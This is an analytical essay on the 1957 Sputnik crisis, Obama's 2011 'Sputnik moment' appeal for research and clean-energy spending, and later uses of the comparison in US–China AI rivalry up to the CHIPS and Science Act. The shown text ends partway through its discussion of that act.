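# Obama's 2011 "Sputnik moment" and the use of Sputnik in arguments about AI competition

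## The Soviet satellite of 1957 and the American response

A "Sputnik moment" is an event, usually a rival's technical feat, that people cite as proof that their country is falling behind and must respond with a national effort. The phrase comes from the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and from the alarm that followed in the United States and allied countries, known as the Sputnik crisis. Barack Obama used it in January 2011 to argue for spending on research and clean energy, and others have since applied it to artificial intelligence. The launch surprised the American government far less than the public, the United States was not far behind, and the best-known education law of the period was in preparation before the launch. Most people who use the phrase have in mind a story that is only partly true, in which the launch took Washington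 completely by surprise, revealed that American science had fallen behind, and set off a crash programme that ended with Americans on the Moon.

### The satellite and the rocket

Sputnik 1 was a 184-pound polished metal sphere, 22 inches across, with four antennas and a radio transmitter. It orbited the Earth about every hour and a half, beeping on frequencies that receivers on the ground could easily pick up. Both superpowers had promised to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a shared research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), explains that Americans had assumed theirs would be first.

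The rocket mattered more than the satellite because it was the R-7, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) whose first successful test the Soviet Union had announced in August. *American Heritage* recounts that experts told reporters a country could fire a nuclear warhead across the ocean at Washington if it could orbit a satellite, but not otherwise. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the same argument to the *New York Times* that week. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who hoped to be president, called the launch proof of "growing Communist superiority in the all-important missile field" and blamed President Dwight Eisenhower's budget cuts.

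The satellite was weaker evidence of a usable Soviet weapon than it seemed. The R-7 was so powerful partly because Soviet engineers could not yet miniaturise their instruments or make lightweight alloys, so they needed a huge rocket to lift their payloads. Their warheads did not yet fit inside its nose cone, and the engineers could not be sure it would land near a target. American officials did not know this in October 1957. A month later the Soviets launched Sputnik II, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog, and this strengthened the impression that they had a large lead.

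The Soviet government seems to have been as unprepared for the reaction as the American government. According to *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* did not put the satellite at the top of its front page the day after the launch. The editors moved it there once they saw the commotion in America.

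### What Washington knew

The CIA had been writing about a Soviet satellite for more than two years before Sputnik's launch, according to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), an article in the agency's own journal. In December 1955, the American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint assessment, that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. By March 1957, they had issued another estimate that a launch was possible that year. Eisenhower and his advisers received both estimates and several briefings.

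This account is good evidence against the idea of total surprise, though an agency long accused of failure has an interest in telling it. It also proves less than people often claim, because the analysts had judged what the Soviets were able to do, not whether or when they would do it. In July 1957 Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, still called the information on timing "very sketchy", and the agency acknowledged in a 1958 internal review that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite."

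The United States could probably have launched a satellite first. On 20 September 1956 an Army team under Wernher von Braun, the designer of Germany's wartime V-2 rocket, fired a Jupiter-C missile to an altitude of 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite. *The Sputnik Effect* (Bracey, 2007) notes that the missile's fourth stage carried sand. A few days after Sputnik, Eisenhower asked his deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, whether the Army's boasts were true. Quarles replied that the Army's Redstone rocket, on which the Jupiter-C was based, could have launched a satellite a year or more earlier.

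The administration had instead chosen the Navy's Vanguard in 1955, knowing that two of its stages were still in development and that it would not be ready before 1958. Eisenhower preferred Vanguard partly because it was unclassified, so American scientists could share its data, and because it would carry better instruments. Keeping it separate from the military missile program also protected missile secrets and avoided delaying the missiles. He planned to use satellites for spying, so he wanted to establish that a satellite may pass over another country without permission. A scientific satellite was the least provocative way to set that precedent, but Sputnik set it first, when no government protested its passing overhead.

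Eisenhower's choice had a logic, but it did not account for prestige, although officials had advised him of its importance. His National Security Council recorded in May 1955 that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige. Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to the president, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". CIA officials pressed the same point in 1954, 1955 and 1956. Any failure of foresight in 1957 was more about how the American public and press would react than about Soviet rocketry.

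### The missile gap

At his press conference on 9 October, Eisenhower said the satellite "does not raise my apprehensions, not one iota". Few believed him, and the reason for his calm was secret. Since 1956 American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet, and the pictures indicated that the Soviets were still testing their ICBM and had made no preparations to deploy it. Dulles advised him to tell the public about the flights, but Eisenhower refused because disclosure would have endangered the flights.

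Eisenhower had asked a panel to study fallout shelters, but its Gaither Report surveyed the whole nuclear balance. The report assumed that the Soviets were already ahead in ICBMs and recommended spending an extra $3–5 billion a year on defence for five years. The National Security Council discussed it on 7 November 1957, and by December the *Washington Post* had printed a summary. Together with Sputnik, the report contributed to the belief in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that John F. Kennedy promised to close when he ran for president in 1960.

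The gap did not exist, as the estimates collected in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review, make plain:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force that analysts expected or counted |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in operation |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. A later estimate in the State Department's published records puts the whole deployment of this first missile at four launchers, all at one complex. The Americans fielded their first ICBM unit in 1959. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the episode by Bird and Bird, concludes that the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

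Bird and Bird's account suggests that in 1957 Eisenhower had good grounds for thinking the Soviets were not far ahead, but no proof of what they would have by 1960. The U-2 covered the Soviet test sites well but missed most of the places where missiles might be deployed, and analysts reasoned that finding none did not mean there were none. The armed services also interpreted the thin evidence differently. For mid-1961, the Air Force, whose share of the budget depended on the threat, expected about 200 Soviet missiles, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Only the Corona satellites, which first returned usable film in August 1960, could photograph enough of the country to settle the question.

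### The response, from November 1957 to September 1958

Eisenhower responded mainly with a televised speech on 7 November 1957. He told viewers that the West was still distinctly stronger overall in military terms than the communist countries, but also, as Time reported that month, that "we could fall behind" unless the country acted. He named James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to the new post of special assistant for science and technology. The physicist Isidor Rabi had suggested such a post in October, at a meeting of government science advisers scheduled before the launch. On 21 November, according to the Eisenhower Library, the president moved the advisers' committee from a lesser office into the White House.

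The speech also addressed the rivalry between the armed services, which critics blamed for the delay in space. The Harvard Crimson's *Ike Describes Science Program Parley Bid* (1957) reports that the Pentagon's missile director would have the defence secretary's full authority over missiles, each new missile programme would have a single manager where possible, and Congress would be asked to make it easier to exchange technical information with friendly countries.

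On 6 December 1957, an American attempt to launch a satellite failed when a Vanguard rocket exploded on its launchpad in front of the press. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik". The Army's Jupiter-C launched the first American satellite, Explorer, on the night of 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. A Vanguard rocket successfully launched a satellite on 17 March.

In February 1958 the Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), later renamed DARPA. Its first purpose was administrative. Eisenhower wanted to take missile defence and other high-technology programmes away from the armed services, which were fighting over them, and the defence secretary also gave the agency all military space work. It is now best known for research that led to the internet.

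Eisenhower at first wanted to leave space to the Defense Department, and on 4 February 1958 he told Republican leaders, "I'd rather have a good Redstone than hit the moon." Killian and his committee persuaded him to support a civilian agency, arguing that military control would restrict scientific research and hamper work with other countries. They proposed building the agency on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body that dated from 1915. Eisenhower sent the plan to Congress on 2 April and signed the law creating NASA on 29 July. Kennedy did not set the goal of a Moon landing until 1961, after the Soviets had put the first man into orbit, and Eisenhower dismissed it as a "stunt".

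Of the American responses to Sputnik, the National Defense Education Act owed the least to the satellite, at least in its origins. Eisenhower's bills for building classrooms had stalled over school desegregation, and Marion Folsom, his secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had turned to mathematics and science teaching as a substitute before the launch. Sputnik gave the plan its momentum and probably its name. The programme Eisenhower sent to Congress on 27 January 1958 would have cost $1.6 billion over four years, for teacher training, equipment, graduate fellowships, foreign languages and 10,000 university scholarships a year. The House cut the scholarships and moved their $120 million into low-interest student loans. Eisenhower, who had never liked the scholarships much, signed the act on 2 September.

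Defence spending rose by about $2 billion, well under what the Gaither panel had asked for in a single year. Much of the missile build-up predated Sputnik. Annual spending on missiles had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957.

### What historians dispute

Few historians now think that Eisenhower should have spent much more, but they disagree about whether he led well. In *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), Divine argues that events vindicated Eisenhower's restraint but that he failed "one of the crucial tests of presidential leadership" because he did not persuade Americans that they were safe. According to Divine, public fear then let Congress push military spending higher than Eisenhower wanted, which led to a real missile gap with the United States ahead.

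Yanek Mieczkowski, in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013), doubts that the country was frightened. He attributes the crisis to "elite voices", mainly politicians and journalists, some of them sincere and others who saw a popular president in difficulty. He argues that defence firms and scientists joined in because they stood to gain.

Polling gives Mieczkowski a fair amount of support. A survey that Claude Robinson began in the days after the launch found that 95 percent of Americans knew about Sputnik, but 40 percent had dismissed it without serious thought, and 80 percent believed the United States was at least level with the Soviet Union or soon would be. The survey continued after the American satellite Explorer reached orbit, which must have made some answers more favorable. Eisenhower's approval fell from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November, but the economy was weak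 and he had just sent troops to desegregate a school in Little Rock, Arkansas. Robinson concluded that Sputnik had added nothing to the decline. If that is right, Eisenhower's trouble lay with Congress and the press, and a better speech might not have helped him much. Disclosing the U-2 might have helped more, but he would have lost the intelligence it gathered.

Wang (2015), in *Sputnik Moments*, finds that most scholars now view Eisenhower's low-key handling of Sputnik favourably, though some fault his public leadership; he cites Divine, Mieczkowski and Matthew Brzezinski's *Red Moon Rising* (2007). Wang emphasises how Eisenhower used the alarm to bring in moderate scientists who favoured arms control and to secure a 1958 law that strengthened the defence secretary against the armed services. The scientists in turn persuaded him to support public funding of science. In 1960 he told them,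 "I am convinced that basic research is a federal responsibility."

It is harder to say how much of the growth in research spending Sputnik caused. Wang describes about a decade of steep increases and says Sputnik gave scientists a new argument for public money, national prestige, which helped physicists win a $100 million accelerator at Stanford. In *The Sputnik Fable* (2008), a column for *Nature*, David Goldston agrees that spending rose but says of the familiar story that "all the particulars are wrong". Research budgets were already growing before the launch. The increases afterwards went mostly to defence and space, and more to development than to research. Later growth in science and education budgets was at least as large, and it came from Lyndon Johnson's domestic programmes and from worries about health and economic competition, without a comparable panic.

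Wang agrees that most of the money went to applied work and development, so the two differ more over the satellite's importance than over the facts. Congress gave the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research, $134 million for 1959, almost $100 million more than the year before. An existing trend is unlikely to explain such a large increase, which suggests that Sputnik mattered, but this was one agency in one year. Goldston also warns that funding can fall once the fear fades. Energy research boomed after the oil embargoes of the 1970s and then collapsed along with the price of oil.

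American schools received the most blame. Critics said the Soviets had launched a satellite first because Russian children were better taught. Bracey points out that the "life-adjustment" teaching they blamed dated only from 1945. A pupil who entered ninth grade that year would have been at most two years out of engineering school when Sputnik was launched, while the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun was already 45.

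The CSIS essay tries to turn this history into a rule for using the phrase "Sputnik moment". It would allow the phrase when the United States is ahead in a technology but is hiding the fact from the public, or when a sensational story will make the public overreact in a way that is likely to produce effective policies and spending. The first case fits American missiles around 1960 better than American satellites in October 1957, when the Soviets had launched first. The second fits ARPA and NASA, but it took years for anyone to know that, so a politician who declares a Sputnik moment right after a foreign success can only guess whether the reaction will be useful. The essay also mistakenly credits the U-2 with most of the CIA's foreknowledge, although the first estimate, of December 1955, came before the overflights began.

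## Obama's "Sputnik moment" speeches and what came of them

Barack Obama was already citing Sputnik more than two years before the address that made his use of it famous, but he changed what he compared it to in that time. On 16 June 2008, as a candidate speaking at Kettering University in Flint, Michigan, he compared the Soviet launch to America's dependence on foreign oil, not to anything involving China. In the passage Wang quotes, Obama conceded that the energy threat "may be less direct" and argued that oil money was paying for bombs "from Baghdad to Beirut".

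In April 2009, three months into his presidency, Obama told the story of Sputnik, NASA and the Moon in his *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences* (2009), but said there would be "no single Sputnik moment" for ending the use of fossil fuels, which he thought made the task harder. He promised to seek a legal cap on carbon emissions, set a goal of spending more than 3 percent of GDP on research and development (R&D), and announced the first money for ARPA-E, an energy research agency modeled on the Pentagon's ARPA.

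By late November 2010, the carbon cap had failed in the Senate, the Democrats had just lost the House of Representatives, and Obama had recently returned from a trip to Asia. His energy secretary, Steven Chu, gave a talk on 29 November asking whether the energy race was a new Sputnik moment. A week later, at Forsyth Technical Community College in North Carolina, Obama (2010) said that "our generation's Sputnik moment is back", and named China and India as the competitors. He repeated the phrase to Congress on 25 January 2011. A Republican House was probably more open to an argument about foreign competition than to a tax or cap on carbon.

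### Chu's evidence about China

Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics, made the most detailed case. His slides, the Department of Energy's *Is the Energy Race our new "Sputnik" Moment?* (2010), begin with Eisenhower's November 1957 warning that the Soviet Union had more scientists and engineers than the United States and was training them faster. Chu then turned to China, which had risen from 14th to second in the world in published research articles in less than 15 years. It had broken ground on 30 nuclear reactors, out of about 50 worldwide, and had just built the fastest supercomputer. It also had 5,612 miles of new high-speed railway under construction, while the United States had none.

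A Department of Energy press release also cites a power line that could carry 6.4 gigawatts nearly 1,300 miles to Shanghai. It lists a coal plant in Shanghai with a claimed efficiency of 45 to 48 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the best American plants. China also made 40 percent of the world's solar panels.

Most of this was evidence that China was building and manufacturing quickly, often with technology it had bought. According to Chu's slide on coal plants, Chinese companies bought two generators from ABB and General Electric, worked with state-funded research centres and universities, built their own version and then exported it to Turkey. Another slide describes Suntech, the world's third-largest maker of solar panels. The company bought its silicon from American suppliers, and its founder was an Australian citizen with an Australian doctorate. It is not obvious that more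 American research would have closed this kind of gap.

Chu nevertheless mainly wanted more research. He noted that the government spent $5.1 billion on energy R&D out of a budget of $3.6 trillion, or 0.14 percent. Almost any research programme looks tiny beside a budget that also pays for pensions, health care and the armed forces, so the percentage is weak evidence for spending more. He raised a better point when he asked whether spending would fall back to its old level after the large one-off sum for energy research in the 2009 stimulus law.

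Near the end of his speech, Chu listed ways 2010 differed from 1957. He said the United States had "much to gain" from cooperating with China and India on energy. Over the next two decades, he expected China to build as much infrastructure as the whole United States had, and 80 percent of the infrastructure India would have in 2030 had yet to be built. Both countries were therefore markets for American companies and places to try out new technology. Chu's policy could succeed partly through sales of American turbines to China, whereas Eisenhower had no hope of selling rockets to Moscow.

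### The passage in the 2011 address

In his *2011 State of the Union Address*, Obama shortened the argument to eight sentences. He said that when the Soviets launched Sputnik, Americans had no idea how to beat them to the Moon, the science "wasn't even there yet," and NASA did not exist. After investing in research and education, he said, the country overtook the Soviets and created new industries and millions of jobs. He left out the differences Chu had described, though he mentioned trade agreements with India and China later in the speech.

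Obama was right that NASA did not yet exist when Sputnik was launched and that nobody knew how to beat the Soviets to the Moon, though in 1957 that was not yet the aim. His account is weakest on the order of events, because research spending was already rising before Sputnik. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D*, federally funded R&D rose from 0.71 percent of GDP in 1953 to 1.31 percent in 1957, a gain of 0.60 points in four years. It rose another 0.55 points over the next seven years, to a peak of 1.86 percent in 1964.

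Better schools cannot have done much to help the United States overtake the Soviets in missiles, since it fielded its first intercontinental missiles in 1959, two years after Sputnik. Overtaking them in human spaceflight took longer, and NASA's funding clearly mattered there. Obama gave no source for his claim about millions of new jobs, and it would be hard to work out how many of them would have existed anyway.

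Obama then asked for R&D at a level not seen "since the height of the Space Race", with the money going to biomedical research, information technology and especially clean energy. He also wanted the United States to be the first country with a million electric vehicles on the road, by 2015, and to get 80 percent of its electricity from clean sources by 2035. He counted nuclear power, natural gas and "clean coal" as clean. He proposed to pay for part of this by ending tax breaks for oil companies.

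### Congress and the money

In the same address, Obama proposed to freeze annual domestic spending for five years. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *President Highlights Innovation and Education in His State of the Union* (2011) quotes him saying that the freeze would bring discretionary spending to its lowest share of the economy since Eisenhower was president. He was therefore asking for a response on the scale of the space race from a budget he had promised not to increase. He argued that cutting research to reduce the deficit was like lightening an overloaded aircraft by removing its engine. Chu had used the same comparison in November, quoting Norman Augustine, a former head of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin.

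Obama's budget request for 2012, sent to Congress that February, included about $148 billion for federal R&D, barely more than in 2010. Cuts to defence development offset increases for civilian research. Obama also asked for $550 million for ARPA-E. Congress provided $275 million, which was still more than the $180 million of the year before.

In August 2011, to end a stand-off over the federal debt limit, Congress passed and Obama signed the Budget Control Act. It capped annual appropriations for ten years and included a threat of automatic cuts, which took effect in March 2013. Federally funded R&D fell 13 percent, from $138.8 billion in 2011 to $120.3 billion in 2016 in 2017 dollars, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The caps contributed to the fall, but the stimulus money was also running out. More than half of the fall was in work that the government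 paid companies to do. Federal money for university research fell by about a tenth.

ARPA-E is the institution that most clearly copies the response to Sputnik, but like the education act of 1958, it was being prepared before the event that was supposed to inspire it. Congress authorised the agency in 2007, under George W. Bush, and the stimulus provided its first $400 million in 2009. It backed risky projects such as a metal-air battery that Chu hoped would take a car 500 miles on one charge. The agency outlasted Obama's presidency, although Donald Trump repeatedly proposed abolishing it in his first term.

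The bankruptcy of Solyndra, a Californian solar panel maker, did more to shape the politics. The Energy Department had guaranteed a $535 million loan for the company's factory in 2009, and Solyndra went bankrupt in the face of foreign competition in September 2011, a month after the Budget Control Act. Republicans in Congress treated the failure as proof that the government should not meddle in the market. Funding a factory is different from funding research, but Obama had blurred the two himself. His first example after the Sputnik passage was a Michigan roofing company making solar shingles with the help of a government loan.

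### What became of the targets

The United States missed its target of a million electric vehicles by 2015. Americans had bought about 400,000 plug-in cars by the end of that year, and the total did not pass a million until the autumn of 2018. China reached a million first, in 2017. The American delay was short by the standards of the car industry, and in 2023 alone Americans bought about 1.4 million plug-in cars.

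Congress never made the electricity target law, and whether the country has met it depends on how one counts natural gas. According to the federal Energy Information Administration, gas supplied about 43 percent of American generation in 2023, renewables 21 percent, nuclear 19 percent and coal 16 percent. If all the gas counts, the total was already about 83 percent, twelve years early. Under the administration's own proposal, however, efficient gas plants would have earned only half credit, which lowers the total to about 62 percent. Without gas it is 40 percent. Coal plants that capture their carbon, the usual meaning of "clean coal", supply almost no electricity. Much of the progress came from cheap shale gas replacing coal, which had little to do with what Obama asked for in 2011.

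The R&D target can be judged either met or missed. R&D intensity is a country's R&D spending divided by its GDP. In 2011 the U.S. figure was 2.73 percent ($426.2 billion divided by $15,599.7 billion), and reaching 3 percent would have taken about $42 billion more. The 2024 total comes from the *Executive Summary* of the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' latest indicators, and the other 2024 figures come from the center's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). Universities, states and charities fund the small remainder of R&D.

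| Year | Total R&D, % of GDP | Federally funded, % of GDP | Business-funded, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 2.79 | 1.86 | 0.86 |
| 2011 | 2.73 | 0.81 | 1.71 |
| 2024 (estimate) | 3.4 | 0.63 | 2.54 |

Total R&D spending as a share of GDP has met Obama's goal and exceeded its space-race peak. It first passed 3 percent in 2019, after he had left office; during his presidency it hardly changed, from 2.78 percent in 2009 to 2.77 percent in 2016. Federal R&D spending alone, as a share of GDP, is about a third of its 1964 level and has fallen further since he spoke. The two measures differ because companies now pay for most American R&D, while in 1964 the government paid for two-thirds of it. A change in how some companies report their R&D lowered the latest totals, so they are not quite comparable with earlier ones, but the change cannot explain the rise.

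Obama's promise covered total R&D spending. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2009) kept by the American Presidency Project said that both public and private investment would count, and Physics Today's *Obama wows scientists with promises of big funding increases for R&D* (2009) noted that industry would have to provide much of the increase. But the decline he cited was in federal spending. He told the National Academy that America's investments had "steadily declined" as a share of national income since the space race, yet on current figures total R&D spending was 2.78 percent of GDP in 2009, almost equal to the 1964 record.

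The federal measure is closer to Obama's Sputnik argument that government has to pay for basic research when companies cannot profit from it. But it exaggerates the loss, because much of the federal money in the 1960s went to developing weapons and spacecraft. Spending on basic research from all sources came to about 0.35 percent of GDP in 1964, 0.47 percent in 2011 and 0.50 percent in 2023. These shares are rough because statisticians have changed how they separate basic research from other work since the 1990s, as the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) explains. Still, they suggest that American science has not shrunk in the way the federal measure alone implies.

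### Objections and a defence

Critics objected to the comparison from the start. The day after the address, an editorial in The Washington Times (2011) complained that nothing "roughly analogous to Sputnik" had happened. This is hard to dispute, because neither of the nearest candidates caused anything like the alarm of 1957. One was the Chinese supercomputer. The other was a set of international test results, published the day after the Forsyth speech, in which Shanghai's students came top and Americans came 25th in mathematics.

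The lack of an enemy was a more serious problem. In Emily Badger's Pacific Standard article *Obama's Sputnik Analogy Still on the Pad*, the historian Clayton Koppes said that in the Cold War "you could almost always expand government" if the purpose was military, which had made NASA and the education act easy to sell. China and India were competitors, but hardly mortal enemies. Koppes also doubted that anyone could give solar panels the glamour of space travel, or that students still knew what Sputnik was. Obama was also asking Americans to borrow and spend less, which Eisenhower and Kennedy had not done.

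Badger thought it might help if Obama were more specific, and suggested a million electric cars as an example. Obama included that target in the January address, but the Washington Times still found no concrete objective comparable to landing a man on the Moon. It said he was "simply touting his new budget proposal". He was promoting the budget, and he said openly that it was coming. The charge of using Sputnik as a pretext applies equally to Eisenhower's education act. The newspaper also said that a true Sputnik moment might come when China landed people on the Moon, which it expected within the decade, but China made no such landing in that time.

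In National Review, the space-policy analyst Rand Simberg rejected the comparison as a "foolish and false analogy", arguing that Sputnik was about the ability to bombard an enemy with nuclear weapons. From the left, emptywheel's blog post *A Sputnik Moment Without the Moon* (2011) agreed that the country needed urgent action but argued that the urgent threat was climate change, which Obama had replaced with a vague race for clean energy. Obama announced the race as his climate adviser, Carol Browner, was resigning. His speeches partly support this criticism, since he talked about carbon pollution at length in 2009 but said only that clean energy would "protect our planet" in 2011.

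The Los Angeles Times article *Will Obama's 'Sputnik moment' fly?* noted that the government had a surplus of $2.6 billion in 1957 but expected a deficit of nearly $1.5 trillion in 2011, with China as its largest foreign creditor. It also reported the doubts of Hu Xingdou, an economist in Beijing, who thought that Westerners sometimes exaggerated other people's success and that the Chinese system lacked the creativity Obama was trying to revive at home. In a Pew poll that January, however, almost half of American voters named China as the world's leading economic power and 31 percent named the United States, although China's economy was about a third the size of America's. Obama was appealing to an existing fear that was partly mistaken, much as the fear of Soviet missiles had been.

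The political scientist Thomas Remington defended the call in *Why America Needs Another "Sputnik Moment" to Tackle National Challenges*, published in March 2013. He argued that Eisenhower and Kennedy had used competition with the Soviets to justify improvements the country needed anyway, in science and education but also in civil rights and the treatment of the poor. On this view, it matters little whether China resembled the Soviet Union, as long as the rivalry gets Americans to fix real weaknesses. That answers the complaint about accuracy better than the complaint about enemies. Remington conceded that even the attacks of 11 September 2001 had not led to a similar effort, and he blamed divided leaders for this.

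### Wang's comparison of the two presidents

Zuoyue Wang looked more closely than the 2011 critics at why Obama got less than Eisenhower did. He counted 130 mentions of Eisenhower in Obama's public statements between 2009 and 2012, compared with 71 by George W. Bush in eight years, though about 70 of Obama's concerned the interstate highways. Among the presidents after Eisenhower, only Lyndon Johnson mentioned Sputnik more often than Obama.

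Wang finds Eisenhower's and Obama's policies "remarkably similar". Both presidents treated a foreign challenge as a matter of science, technology and education more than of weapons, and both favoured basic research and long-term solutions. Both also brought respected scientists into government. Eisenhower appointed James Killian, and Obama appointed Chu and his science adviser, John Holdren. Wang also considers both presidents pragmatic, because Eisenhower came to support public funding of basic research and Obama supported natural gas and nuclear power alongside the wind and solar power he preferred.

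According to Wang, Obama lacked the "Cold War liberal consensus". In the 1950s moderates in both parties agreed that the country had to resist communism abroad and could deal with poverty and racism at home through gradual reform and economic growth. They judged science policy largely by whether it served national security. Conflicts over Vietnam and civil rights broke that agreement in the late 1960s, and the end of the Cold War removed what was left of its purpose. Nuclear weapons, which had needed the country's best physicists in Eisenhower's time, had become a mature technology. The arguments over science under Obama were about energy, the environment, education and health, which divided the parties more than defence did. Some Republicans tried to stop his officials from holding scientific exchanges with China.

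This explanation is mostly convincing, but the attacks on Eisenhower over Sputnik showed that the 1950s were less harmonious than the word "consensus" suggests. The important difference is that the opposition accused the president of spending too little in 1957 and too much in 2011. Party was also not the only obstacle, since Wang notes that Democrats from coal states helped to stop climate legislation. He called Obama's energy policy at the end of the first term a "mixed success" because clean energy had grown and gas production had boomed, but there was no climate law.

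Wang also describes a change that no domestic agreement could have reversed. The United States produced about half of the world's output in the 1950s and less than a quarter by the 2010s, according to a 2012 report by Obama's science advisers. When it dominated the world economy, it could pay for basic research that was free for anyone to use and still expect to gain the most from it. Now other countries could use the results almost as well. The advisers still wanted more money for basic research, but also wanted every country to pay its share, because otherwise each would wait for the others to fund it. Like Chu's list of differences, this is an argument for cooperation, and it fits badly with the idea of a race. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics estimates that by 2024 China had passed the United States as the largest performer of R&D, with $1.028 trillion against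 $1.009 trillion after adjusting for prices. China was still spending a smaller share of its GDP, 2.7 percent against 3.4 percent.

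## From AlphaGo to the CHIPS and Science Act, 2016 to 2022

The next well-known use of the comparison reversed the roles, with China as the country shocked by an American company's achievement. DeepMind, a British firm that Google had bought in 2014, developed AlphaGo, a program for playing the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and in May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player.

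### Kai-Fu Lee's argument

Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google China and now heads a Beijing venture-capital fund, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AlphaGo's victories were China's Sputnik moment. He wrote that most Americans barely noticed the program's match against Lee Sedol, but that it drew more than 280 million viewers in China, where Go began. Chinese investors, entrepreneurs and students then rushed into artificial intelligence. Less than two months after Ke Jie's last defeat by AlphaGo, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2017 Chinese investors supplied 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI, passing the United States for the first time.

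The evidence of public excitement is good, although Kai-Fu Lee conceded that it "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu had their biggest spike of 2016 right after AlphaGo's victory. But the government blocked live coverage of the Ke Jie match, so the second defeat was much less public. The funding figure is weaker evidence because it covers all of 2017 and the plan appeared only in July. Lee also had an interest in the story because he invested in Chinese AI companies.

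The main evidence that the Go defeats influenced Chinese officials comes from two unnamed professors who had advised Beijing on AI and spoke to the *New York Times*. According to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, they said the defeats had played a role in the State Council's ambitions. Ding relies on the same two professors for the phrase "Sputnik moment", and so does an article that the Washington research institute CNAS (2017) posted that August. The claim therefore has less support than its frequent repetition suggests.

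### The Chinese plans that came before

The dates in Ding's report allow a rough test of the causal claim, with the two matches added here:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2006 | Fifteen-year science plan, with 16 large state projects |
| May 2015 | "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Five-year plan for the robotics industry |
| July 2016 | List of 15 new state "megaprojects", with no separate one for AI |
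| October 2016 | Obama's White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | China adds AI as the 16th megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan |

Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have inspired the plan. A *New York Times* article from the time of the match, quoted in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*, describes Beijing as already preparing a multibillion-dollar AI initiative. Lee Sedol's defeat is more likely to have inspired it. The month after that match, Chinese military researchers held a workshop on what it meant for command decisions. But four months after the match, AI still had no megaproject of its own. It got one only after the White House reports, which had also set off a large spike in Baidu searches. Some analysts saw similarities between those reports and the State Council's plan.

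AlphaGo probably gave more urgency to work already under way, much as Sputnik did for the National Defense Education Act of 1958. American policy may have mattered as much as AlphaGo. Ding warns that analysts easily assume another government reacts to events as their own would.

In one respect, the Sputnik comparison fits China in 2016 better than the United States in 1957, because China really was behind. Ding's index of each country's share of the world's AI capabilities gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. China trailed in chips, research and commercial activity and led only in access to data. Ding calls the index a first estimate, but the gap is large enough that a fair amount of error would not erase it. The State Council set correspondingly high targets for the core AI industry, which was to produce 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) of output by 2020, about ten times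 the estimate for 2017, and 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

### The comparison returns to Washington

Americans soon took the Chinese plan as a warning. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) used the language of war to describe a plan for research and industrial growth, and reported China's "Sputnik moment" and its goal of catching up with the United States by 2020. One of the myths Ding wanted to correct was that China was winning an AI arms race.

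By 2021 the official tone was closer to Axios than to Ding. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its *Final Report* warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commissioners wrote that AI was not a single breakthrough and that the contest was "not like the space race to the moon". They still borrowed from the response to Sputnik when they asked for a "National Defense Education Act II", with thousands of new fellowships. They also wanted $32 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2026, and enough support for chipmaking to keep the United States two generations ahead of China.

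In October 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a comparison closer to the original meaning of Sputnik than the case Congress was then considering, because it involved a rival's rocket. China had tested a hypersonic glider that summer that travelled around the world. Milley told Bloomberg that he did not know if this was quite a Sputnik moment but thought it was "very close to that". China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft.

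### Who used Sputnik to argue for the Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 combined two proposals from 2020. One, the Endless Frontier Act by the Democrat Chuck Schumer and the Republican Todd Young, would have given the National Science Foundation (NSF) $100 billion over five years for work on new technologies. The other, by the Republican John Cornyn and the Democrat Mark Warner, would have subsidised chip factories.

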